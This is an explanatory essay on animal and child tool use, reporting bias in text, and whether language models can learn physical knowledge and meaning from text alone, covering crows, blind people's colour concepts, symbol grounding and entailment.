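Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), followed this up by offering the birds only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times. The male got it once, with a straight wire. Betty usually tried the straight wire first, then wedged one end in sticky tape or held it with her feet and pulled the other end with her beak. She had used ready-made hooks, but her only known experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners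 a year earlier. Weir and colleagues knew of no way she could have learned the method by imitation or by being rewarded for chance movements.

However, researchers had caught Betty in the wild as a young bird, and nobody knew at the time that wild crows bend their tools. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught crows that made hooked tools from plant stems. Ten bent the stems on purpose. Most held the stem underfoot and pulled with the beak, and one wedged it into a hole first, much as Betty had wedged her wire. Wire bends more sharply than a stem, so the same movements would turn it into a hook. Betty may have been following a routine her species already had.

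Rutz and colleagues point out that the original experiment had no condition in which a straight wire would do, though they do not claim that Betty lacked any understanding of hooks. If she had bent the wire in that condition too, it would have suggested a routine. If she had left it straight, she would probably have been adapting the tool to the task. A later study, *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), came closer to this test by giving Betty aluminium strips, some of which she had to straighten to reach the food. She modified them appropriately on four of five such trials, which is harder to explain as a fixed habit of bending, though five trials are very few.

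Rutz and colleagues think rooks are now the most convincing case of an animal spontaneously making hooks from wire. Captive rooks have done this, and wild rooks do not seem to use foraging tools. They may, however, bend twigs when they build nests.

Not every skill typical of a species is inherited. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of how animals come to use tools, describes the stepped tools that some New Caledonian crows cut from pandanus leaves. Captive adults that had never made these tools did not make them when given the leaves, though they were good with sticks. Young crows watch their parents closely and take a year or more to become as skilled. An inherited routine should not depend on watching others or long practice, so giving an inexperienced animal the right material helps to separate inheritance from learning.

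### Children and hooks

Young children do badly at Betty's problem. Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn't child's play*, gave children a bucket in a tube and something bendable in place of the wire. Only 7% of four-to-five-year-olds and 36% of five-to-six-year-olds made a hook on their own. Letting the children play with the materials beforehand did not help. Yet four-to-seven-year-olds chose a ready-made hook when offered one, and even three-year-olds could easily make a hook after an adult showed them how.

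So the children could recognise what a hook could do but rarely thought of making one. Betty had used hooks before, which matters when comparing her with the children. The University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation* summarises experiments from 2017 in which children solved the problem more often after using a ready-made hook. The researchers concluded that four-to-seven-year-olds do at least as well as birds of the crow family.

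Children retain what they learn from a demonstration, but they do not always apply it to a new task. Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014) went back to one school after three months and found that about 70% of the children now made the hook without help (*Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*). In another experiment, five-to-six-year-olds had little trouble when the tube and the pipe cleaner had a different size or colour. But children who had learned to bend a pipe cleaner did not work out how to make a hook by joining pieces of wooden dowel.

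### Using one tool to get another

Some problems require an animal to use one tool to fetch another, which it then uses to reach the food. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested seven crows on tasks that required up to three tools in a row. They stress that such sequences do not prove planning. If every part of the problem is in view, a crow could deal with each step as it comes.

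In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) hid the stages of a tool-use task from one another behind a wooden screen. A crow started with a short stick. Three sides of the screen each held a different item: a stone in a tube, a longer stick in a tube, and meat on a platform that collapsed when a stone fell on it. The crow had to use the short stick to get the stone, ignore the longer stick, and carry the stone to the platform. When it chose where to take the short stick, it could not see what it would need next.

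Eleven of 14 crows eventually solved this problem, and four of them got at least 16 of their first 20 trials right. A crow choosing at random between the stone and the longer stick would do that well about six times in a thousand. Eight crows went on to a harder experiment in which they sometimes started with a stone and could go straight to the platform. Four learned to do so when they could and to fetch another tool when they couldn't.

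Gruber and colleagues call their results with crows conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead with tools. The results make a purely step-by-step account hard to defend, but the crows had a lot of training. They averaged about 31 errors in one preparatory stage, and they did worse on problems that began with a stone. One bird got all 20 trials right in the first experiment and then failed the second. The researchers leave open whether the crows imagine the whole sequence or only the main decisions in it.

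### Newly hatched chicks

Crows, apes and children have had months or years to learn about objects before anyone tests them, but newly hatched chicks have not. *Origins of Knowledge* describes imprinting, in which chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally their mother, and follow it. If the object disappears, the chick will go looking for it.

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, used this to run an experiment close to the drawbridge experiment, but measured where the chicks searched instead of how long they looked. After the object disappeared, each chick chose between two screens that differed in slant, height or width. Only one screen could have hidden the object, and the chicks consistently went to that one. Even chicks that had been kept from touching or pecking the object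 beforehand did this, so they had not learned that it was solid by bumping into it.

The chick results are good evidence that an animal can have some knowledge about hidden solid objects with almost no chance to learn it. They make it more plausible that human infants start with the same knowledge, but they do not show it. They also mean that behaviour can be inherited and still reflect physical knowledge. The chicks' ability is probably inherited, but it works for slant, height and width, so it is more general than a routine for bending stems, which is useful only when there is something to bend.

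### The transfer test

The best of these experiments test transfer. The researcher changes how a problem looks while keeping its causes the same, or keeps a familiar cue but changes how it relates to the outcome, then watches what the animal does before it has had time to learn the new version. An animal following a perceptual rule should fail when the cue disappears or calls for the opposite action. An animal that relies on trial and error should make a new round of errors. To rule out an inherited routine, researchers can use a problem that the routine doesn't solve or a species that doesn't have it. If an animal passes all of these tests, causal understanding is the remaining explanation, but few individual animals have faced more than one or two of them.

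Failing a tool-use test is weaker evidence than passing one. Children who choose a hook may not think of making one, and chimpanzees that do badly with two rakes may do well with one. Knowledge can also transfer partly, as hook-making does from one pipe cleaner to another but not to dowel. *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass*, in *National Geographic*, reports another limit, from a 2014 study by Taylor and others. Babies could learn about a cause just by observing it and then bring about the effect themselves, but crows, though skilled with tools, could not.

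Researchers have also adapted problems from animal studies for artificial agents, most directly in the Animal-AI tests. The same standard can apply to a crow, a child or a model: it knows something about the physical world to the extent that the knowledge transfers to a changed problem and guides what it does there. An animal that knows about holes should keep its food away from one in an apparatus it has never seen, but should pull the food towards the hole when that is the only way to get it out.

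## How knowledge of the world gets into text and what writers leave out

A text-only model has no direct experience of the physical world, so it relies on what people write. Something happens, somebody notices it and writes about part of it, and training picks up some of what they wrote. Each of these steps can lose information. For example, a cook hears a cup break and later writes "broke another cup today", leaving out the height of the shelf, the tiles and the shape of the pieces. Many different accidents could have led to that sentence, so nobody can work out from it exactly what happened. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) describes text as a partial and lossy view of the state of the world.

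### Physical facts in word counts

A large collection of sentences can reveal more than its sentences state individually. Distributional learning means learning about a word, and indirectly about the thing it names, from the other words that appear near it. The invented counts below show how often four expressions might appear in every 10,000 sentences that contain a given word.

| Word | "shattered" | "dented" | "wrapped in newspaper" | "swept up" |
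|---|---|---|---|---|
| vase | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| wine glass | 50 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| saucepan | 0 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| cushion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| plint | 0 | 0 | 18 | 16 |

A reader who had never handled any of these things could work out from the table that vases and wine glasses break and saucepans don't. "Plint" is a made-up word, and in this table nobody writes that a plint shattered. But people wrap plints in newspaper and sweep them up, so plints are probably fragile too. One way to compare two rows is to treat them as vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the counts are in the same proportions and 0 if there is no column where both have counts. The cosine is 0.58 for plint and vase, and 0.05 for plint and saucepan. Fish also gets wrapped in newspaper, so a single column can mislead, and real systems use far more than four. Even then, a reader couldn't tell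 from these counts how far a plint can fall before it breaks.

In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan asked how English conveys that blue is cold and red is hot. They trained a simple model on fiction to represent each word as a vector, then subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" to get a direction. The more closely a colour word's vector points in that direction, the hotter the colour is by this measure. Across nine colours and 17 such scales, these measurements helped to predict people's ratings of the colours, including those of 12 people blind from birth.

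They then removed sentences from the training text to find out which ones mattered. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word such as "cold", about 1% of the text, made no measurable difference. Removing sentences with linking words such as "ice", which people had named as connecting blue with cold, weakened the predictions considerably. The amount of text removed is unlikely to explain this, because it was 31%, and another version that removed 80% did less damage. The model had learned that blue is cold mostly from sentences that mention only one of the two, much as a reader of the table learns about plints.

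*Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found that a simple model trained on fiction predicted people's colour associations better than GPT-4 did. So more text and a larger network do not always help if the useful patterns are concentrated in one kind of writing.

Some physical information gets into text without anyone describing what they see. Web pages contain colour codes, such as #FFFF00 for yellow. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, point out that these codes appear among ordinary sentences about the page's subject. A model can therefore learn which colours go with which topics from designers' colour choices as well as writers' words.

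### A limit on what a model can learn from text

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that limits how much information can survive such a path. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. For a model trained only on a certain body of text,

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; text)

To prove it, take the information that the text and the model together have about the world, and split it up in two ways, with the bar meaning "given":

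I(world; text, model) = I(world; text) + I(world; model | text)

I(world; text, model) = I(world; model) + I(world; text | model)

Everything the model has from the world came through the text. For someone who already has the text, the model adds nothing, and the last term in the first line is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(world; model) = I(world; text) − I(world; text | model)

The subtracted term is the information about the world that is in the text but not in the model. It cannot be negative, so the model cannot contain more information about the world than the text does.

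One of eight cups in a row on a shelf is blue, and it is equally likely to be in any position, so identifying its position takes 3 bits. If the only sentence ever written about the shelf is that the blue cup is in the left half, the text contains only 1 of those bits, and no training method can get more out of it. A second person writes that the blue cup is nearer to an end of the row than to the middle, which leaves the first two positions. A third writes that the blue cup has a cup on each side, so it must be second from the left. None of the three wrote down its position, but together their sentences contain all 3 bits.

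The inequality therefore does not imply that text-only models must know little about the world. The limit depends on all the text together, which includes writing by millions of people and recorded readings from thermometers, telescopes and other instruments. The same kind of limit applies to a child, whose brain can have no more information about the world than came in through its senses and its genes. The inequality only holds if text is the model's only source, and that is no longer true once people have rated the model's answers.

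A model can also fall far short of the limit. Alaswad and colleagues wrote the complete rules of a game, FLUX, in ordinary English and turned them into a simulator. Agents that learned by playing in the simulator won about 79% of their games, against 11% for language models that worked from text. The agents had the advantage of practice, but the written rules contained enough information to build a working simulator, and the language models did not make good use of it.

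Alaswad and colleagues think more text may not be enough to recover the world behind it, because different situations can produce the same words. Whether it is enough depends on what the extra text adds. A thousand more people writing that the blue cup is on the left would not help identify the situation, but one person mentioning what is next to the cup would identify it. More text helps most if different people leave out different things, but people tend to leave out the same things.

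### Why people write more about murder than breathing

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives word counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. People were described as late 368,922 times and as on time 23,997 times. A program that collected general facts from text found nearly a million references to human eyes but fewer than 1,600 to human spleens.

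They also compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of mentions of crashes on the web. The last column here divides the mentions by that year's crashes. The web pages were not all about 2006, so the ratios are mainly useful for comparing the rows.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
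| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

A reader who judged risk by these mentions would be far too afraid of flying. Cyc, an early knowledge system, made a similar mistake when it concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had information about famous people from that time.

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people try to say as much as their listener needs and no more, which partly explains what writers leave out. Someone who writes that they bought a book doesn't usually add that they then owned it. People also write about what interests them, so a report on a forest fire will mention the houses that burned but probably not the chipmunks.

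Gordon and Van Durme suspected that people almost never state some of what they know because they are born knowing it or learn it before they can talk. Their examples include the facts that a solid object persists over time and that it cannot be in two places at once. Psychologists test infants for this kind of knowledge, and anyone old enough to write has long taken it for granted.

Elemental Cognition, an AI company, made the same argument on its blog at the time of GPT-3. In its example, Manny brings a hot roast to the table, and Emma tells him to watch out and says she has moved the water for him. To explain why she moved it, a reader has to imagine the glass tipping over, which neither of them mentions. The company concluded that people use language to point to parts of a model of the world they already share, and that this model may not be in their writing for a computer to extract.

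But people often reveal their expectations without stating them. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the "but" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break. "The tree had no branches" would not be worth writing if trees didn't normally have them, and a person's complaint that both their legs hurt implies that they have two. Emma's warning likewise implies what she expects of spilled water. A learner that only counts statements will miss most of this, but one that predicts the next word could benefit from it, because what people expect affects what they write next.

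### Language models and the colour of bananas

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models fill in sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the results with how often people really do things like blink, eat and die. All three matched the real frequencies less well than raw word counts did, mainly because they overestimated how often rare events happen. BERT gave "died" an 11.4% probability of completing "The person ___", possibly because its training data included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

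The models' predictions of what follows from an event were just as uneven. Given a prompt about a man who turned on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 model wrote that water gushed out of the sink when it chose words by one method, and that the man's blood sprayed everywhere when it chose them by another. Shwartz and Choi also tried using sentences like "but it didn't break" to help the models choose between two possible outcomes. This usually made the results worse, because the models gave too little weight to the word "not".

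However, a model's word probabilities do not necessarily reflect its beliefs. A model that predicts text well should give "murdered" a higher probability than "breathed" in many places, because people write it more often. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) illustrates the difference with a coin toss. If a text says that someone always reports how the coin landed, the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" should match the coin's. Otherwise, they may reflect which results people choose to mention. A high probability for "died" after "The person" is therefore weak evidence that a model expects people to die more often than they eat.

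Colour is a fairer test, because researchers can ask directly what is typical. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had people rate how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. In a huge collection of books, "green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers gave a colour in about 6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and in about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars. The researchers then gave language models sentences like "Most bananas are ___". The models' answers matched the word counts more closely than they matched people's judgments, and Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

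That conclusion did not hold up well for colour. A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) ran the same test on larger models. The results below are for the 198 objects with one typical colour. The two large models saw five solved examples first.

| Source of the answer | Typical colour correct |
|---|---|
| Word counts from books | 43.9% |
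| GPT-2 | 40.4% |
| RoBERTa | 42.9% |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 80.8% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 82.3% |

The researchers examined ten of PaLM's answers that had been marked as errors, and only one was clearly wrong, that picnic baskets are red. As PaLM grew, its answers became more like people's judgments and slightly less like the word counts. The researchers had counted only colours that came directly before the object's name, so the larger models may have learned the answers from longer passages. They may also have learned how people use "most", since a writer who mentions a green banana is usually talking about one banana. Either way, the information was in the text, and the earlier models had failed to extract it.

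A text-only version of GPT-4 has since done even better, answering brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. The leading models of 2026 are multimodal, so this comparison can't include them.

### What people born blind know about sight

People born blind can learn about colour only through language, since nothing they can hear or touch corresponds to it. Landau and Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who already knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes.

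Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared what blind and sighted adults know about how animals look, and found that the two groups agreed on a good deal. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. The groups disagreed most about colour, which sighted people found the easiest feature to describe. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions they had heard, colour should have been among the things they knew best. Instead, they seem to work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, for example that a mammal that lives on land has legs (Neuroscience News, *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*).

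Working out in this way that polar bears are white requires knowing something about snow and hunting, and even then the conclusion is far from certain. In work by Kim and others, only half of the blind participants called polar bears white and bananas yellow, while all the sighted participants did. The two groups agreed much more about how colour works. Both thought, for instance, that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The magazine The Psychologist reports that blind and sighted people also drew much the same conclusions about completely new objects when they knew only what type of object each one was.

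Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, gave a similar problem to 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only GPT-4. They asked how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and bright colours would help only one object in each pair do its job. All three groups gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, and a sighted person's at 0.72. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of either blind or sighted people.

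The results are different when we compare how many more colours the first object in each pair got than the second. On that measure, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the blind group (0.6) but not reliably with the sighted group (0.23). This would make sense if GPT-4 and blind people both relied on what they had learned from language about an object's purpose, while sighted people also remembered their own books and manuals. But 30 pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the gap between those two numbers.

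One blind participant explained an answer about fairy tale books by saying that they are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what colours are for or remembers enough text to give similar answers. A model that has processed thousands of sentences about polar bears can answer that they are white without inferring it, so its correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding than a blind person's good guess about an unfamiliar object.

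People born blind learn from more than text. They have held cups, heard them break and walked around tables, so words like "round", "heavy" and "behind" already mean something to them when they hear what an elephant looks like. They also learn language in conversation, where they can ask questions. Their knowledge of what things look like shows how much language can add to a body and four other senses, and those senses can help directly with most properties of an object other than its colour. Even so, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people differ in the fine detail of what they know, most of all about animals, which people mostly know by sight.

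### The obvious and the inexpressible

Writers leave some things out because they are too obvious and others because nobody knows how to say them. One way to tell these apart is to ask people to write down what was left out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) did this with photo captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They estimated that only about 0.1% of two billion web captions described where things were in relation to each other. Captions also rarely gave exact numbers or described what was absent, what had happened before, or what would happen next.

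Kamath and colleagues then paid people to write captions for the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, people mentioned what was absent in only 2% of captions, and what happened before or after in 2%. When asked for these things, they included them in 52% and 44% of captions, respectively. Kamath and colleagues argue that this shows the information is not hard to put into words. Asking for longer captions, by contrast, only produced more of what people already tended to mention.

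Weight is also easy to describe, but few people have a reason to write that a drill is heavier than a toy brick. In *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that OPT-175B, a text-only model from 2022, identified what objects are made of 85% of the time but did no better than chance at picking the heavier of two objects. The objects in each pair differed by at least a pound, which a person would feel at once. That model is long out of date, and its failure may have had more to do with how it learned than with the text. Either way, a list of objects and their weights would supply the missing facts.

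The philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge that is harder to write down. He called it tacit knowledge and summed it up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". A familiar example is how hard to grip a glass. Some of this does fit into a textbook. If a finger and thumb press on opposite sides of a glass of mass m, each with force N, and the friction coefficient is μ, the glass stays up as long as

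2μN ≥ mg

Holding a 300-gram glass takes about 3 newtons of force on each side if the friction coefficient is 0.5. But someone who picks up a wet glass doesn't know the coefficient and never calculates the force. They feel the glass begin to slip and tighten their fingers before they could describe what is happening. If asked afterwards how hard they squeezed, they would probably say "not too hard", which is true but doesn't help anyone who has never held a glass.

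Asking such a person for more detail, as Kamath and colleagues did with captions, would not help much, because the person doesn't know the numbers either. Pressure sensors on their fingertips could record them, and a file of those readings would count as text. Some tacit knowledge can therefore be put into text even if the person who has it cannot explain it. But people seldom make such recordings and almost never publish them with a recipe, and the readings would describe only one hand holding one glass.

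## Whether word patterns alone can carry meaning

Some philosophers and linguists see a deeper problem with learning from text than the details writers leave out. Even a complete record of how a hand grips a glass would still consist only of symbols. In their view, a model trained on every sentence ever written would learn which words go together but not what any of them mean.

### The dictionary and the octopus

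Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, described two versions of learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In the first, which he considered difficult, the learner already speaks another language. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, but Harnad thought they succeed only because they have a first language and know about the world. In the second, which he considered impossible, the learner has no language at all. He thought AI programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules were in this position. He proposed connecting some words to the senses. For example, a learner sees many horses, learns which features distinguish them from donkeys, and attaches a name to them. That name can then be used to define other words.

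*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words would need such a connection. Suppose a dictionary has only five entries.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| cup | small mug |
| mug | big cup |
| tankard | big mug |

Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "big" and "small" in terms of each other, and does the same for "cup" and "mug". A person who understands "not" and has learned "big" and "cup" by looking at things can work out the rest. Knowing only "big" or only "cup" would not be enough, because the two pairs are defined separately. A real dictionary is much larger, but it also has circular definitions, so nobody could learn all of it from definitions alone.

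Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, applied this to language models in a dialogue with GPT-4. A model can make the definition of a tankard as long and precise as anyone likes. In the preprint, *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls such a model a "super-dictionary" and expects that about the same number of words would still need a connection from outside it. The model can teach new words to people because they have already connected some words to the world, but its own words remain unconnected. Harnad admits that he did not expect ChatGPT to do so well and that nobody fully understands how it does. He suggests that language on this scale has regularities that help. He also thinks that understanding involves a feeling, which GPT-4 lacks, so his denial that it understands is partly about consciousness.

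The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of the argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. The other islander writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has picked up some sticks, and that she needs advice. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has no experience of bears or sticks.

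Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, which gave incoherent advice, and they argued that no model trained only on text could do simple arithmetic. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 blog post, Julian Michael reports that GPT-3 soon got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable advice about bears. Michael thinks neither result settles the matter. The octopus illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. Bender and Koller claim only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose the octopus, so a model could pass many tests without refuting them.

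Without the octopus, the argument has three premises:

1. The meaning of a sentence is a relation between the sentence and something outside language, namely what the speaker wants to get across.
2. A text-only model receives sentences and nothing from outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from only one of the two things it connects.

Bender and Koller conclude that a text-only model cannot learn meaning. Their argument depends mostly on the last premise, which is true of some relations. For example, studying cloakroom tickets will not tell anyone what the coats look like, because the attendant hands out the tickets in order. But people write "bear" more often when there is a bear, and they write different things about bears than about sheep, so text contains evidence about what is outside it. Bender and Koller's conclusion could still hold if that evidence is never enough to work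 out the whole relation.

### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. Programmers often write tests such as "assert 2+2 == 4", and these usually pass, so code contains hints about what its expressions mean. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with even better hints, one that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always get a correct answer.

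Their first theorem shows that the learner can always succeed for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can appear, a property they call strong transparency. Suppose a language has only the digits 1 to 9 and a plus sign. The learner lists every possible string in a fixed order, starting with the shortest. It tests whether "2+2" equals "1", then "2", and so on, gets a yes at the fourth string, and records the number 4. It records the same number for "1+3". Two expressions get the same record exactly when they have the same value. The record is only a position in the list, so a different order could produce a different number. The learner can therefore identify equal expressions without any information connecting "4" to a quantity of four things.

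The second theorem covers languages in which an expression's value can depend on its context. Suppose M is a fixed number, possibly infinite, that the learner isn't told. One program prints whether n is less than M, and another always prints "True". The learner can pick any n and ask whether the two printed expressions have the same value. If the answer is yes for every n up to 1,000, M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the expressions differ when n is 1,001. Asking more questions only moves the problem to a larger number, so no finite set of questions is enough for every possible M.

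The proof is sound, but it is weak evidence that the learner needs senses. A sighted person limited to the same questions would also fail. The theorem requires the learner to be right for every n, however large. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find M, or learn that it is beyond that range, in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder than code because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what is happening around the speaker.

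Context seems to matter for real networks. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained models on expressions from a small, strongly transparent logical language. The models learned to work out the expressions' values and compare them. When the researchers removed only the transparency, the models had difficulty.

### Entailment and what people choose to say

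A speaker's choice of what to say next also contains evidence about meaning. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) showed how to use this evidence to detect entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. An ideal language model has probabilities that exactly match how often people produce each text.

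Suppose John has zero, one, two or three cats, with equal probability. Speakers know how many he has, and their language has only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". Each speaker says two sentences, choosing at random each time from the true ones.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at least two | at least two | 1/8 |
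| at least two | at least one | 1/8 |
| at least one | at least one | 3/8 |
| at least one | at least two | 1/8 |

After saying "John has at least two cats", speakers are just as likely to add "John has at least one cat" as to repeat themselves, because both sentences are true whenever John has at least two cats. After "John has at least one cat", they are less likely to add "John has at least two cats" than to repeat themselves, because he may have only one. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that x entails y exactly when such speakers are as likely to follow x with y as to repeat x, that is, when p(xy) = p(xx). A learner could therefore find entailments just by counting how often each pair of sentences occurs.

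People do not pick true sentences at random, so the paper also considers speakers who try to be informative and brief, as Grice said people do. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, stop) = p(yy) / p(y, stop)

where "stop" means that the speaker says nothing more. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping there, and the right side makes the same comparison after y. They are equal when y is as pointless after x as it is after itself.

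Estimating the probability of sentences by counting how often each one occurs would take far too much text. The paper estimates that four-word sentences would need about ten billion training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and that ten-word sentences would need ten million times more. A language model would therefore have to estimate the probabilities of sentences that are not in its training text.

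Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled. It detected entailment well above chance, and it generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. However, most kinds of sentence were more likely to appear when the previous ones entailed them, although the theory predicted the opposite. People repeat themselves more than the theory assumes, for example when they explain something. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas the theory predicted at most about 0.005%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about entailment, but the researchers needed labelled examples to find out whether a higher probability indicated entailment or its absence.

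These results count against the claim that text reveals nothing about meaning. But entailment is a relation between sentences, so one can know that "John has at least two plints" entails "John has at least one plint" without knowing what a plint is.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

Another reply is that meaning does not have to be a relation to something outside language. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics.

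In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) gives several reasons to take this view seriously. A person can invent a notation to solve a problem and mean something by each symbol without intending to communicate with anyone. The phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" is meaningful although that baby does not exist yet. In one study, changing a raccoon's observable properties did not seem to change what children thought made it a raccoon, so their concept was not just a description of how raccoons look.

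If conceptual role semantics is right, the important question about a text-only model is whether its concepts relate to each other as ours do. Pavlick considers whether they could be isomorphic to the concepts of a system with senses, meaning that every concept in one system has a counterpart in the other and the relations between concepts match. Pavlick knows of no proof that settles this for human meaning, and objects that an existing impossibility proof relies on treating meaning as reference. That leaves the question to experiments. Those that map a model's colour and direction words onto real colours and directions have had some success.

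Coelho Mollo and Millière think relations between concepts cannot be enough for meaning. A novel can be as consistent as a history book, and countless consistent networks of concepts do not describe our world. Something outside the network has to explain why a model has one that does. A supporter of conceptual role semantics can accept this and reply that the model's network fits our world because people wrote the training text about it. But that reply relies partly on the text's origin, in addition to the relations between concepts.

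### Reference borrowed from other people

Pavlick also has a reply for people who think meaning does require reference. We can refer to people and places we know only from reading. Pavlick's example is her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, whom readers can now refer to because they got the name from someone who knows her. A model that learned "red" from people who have seen red would refer to the color in the same way.

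One response uses Harnad's distinction between direct and indirect connections. Readers who learn the name "Jean Pavlick" already know what a grandmother is and have met some. A text-only model would have to borrow every word it has. That is possible if borrowing a word only requires getting it from someone who can already use it, but not if the borrower must already have some words of its own.

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain what it would take for a model's internal states themselves to refer to things. Most philosophers who work on this think two kinds of connection matter. One is causal, where a state carries information about something, as smoke does about fire, and the system uses that information. The other is historical, where evolution or learning has given the state a function. For example, evolution selected some cells in the visual part of the brain because they respond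 to edges. A cell's response can therefore be wrong, because a cell that responds when there is no edge is failing to perform its function.

On this account, more senses would not automatically help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would know far more than a text-only model about how the world looks and moves. But its contact with the world would be no more direct, because it too would have learned from other people's records.

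They argue that some language models have the right connections, particularly those that developers train further with people's ratings of their answers. Such training can reward a model for getting things right, and so give its internal states the function of representing the world. If raters check whether a recipe worked, the states may acquire the function of tracking what happens to eggs in an oven, but if raters just choose the answer that sounds better, that function may be to track what raters like.

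Chalmers goes further than the others and argues that a being without senses could still think, for instance about mathematics. If he is right, a model's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think, though it may be unable to think for some other reason.

### Swapping left and right

Suppose someone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in everything ever written. A model trained on the original text would assign the result a much lower probability, because it would describe cats barking. Swapping "left" and "right" wherever they name a side would change the probability much less. "The cup is left of the plate, so the plate is right of the cup" would become "The cup is right of the plate, so the plate is left of the cup", which is just as sensible.

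If "left" and "right" were swapped throughout a body of text, some sentences would reveal the swap, such as "most people are left-handed" and "English is written from right to left." So a model can learn from ordinary text that "right" names the side of the hand most people write with, but not which side that is.

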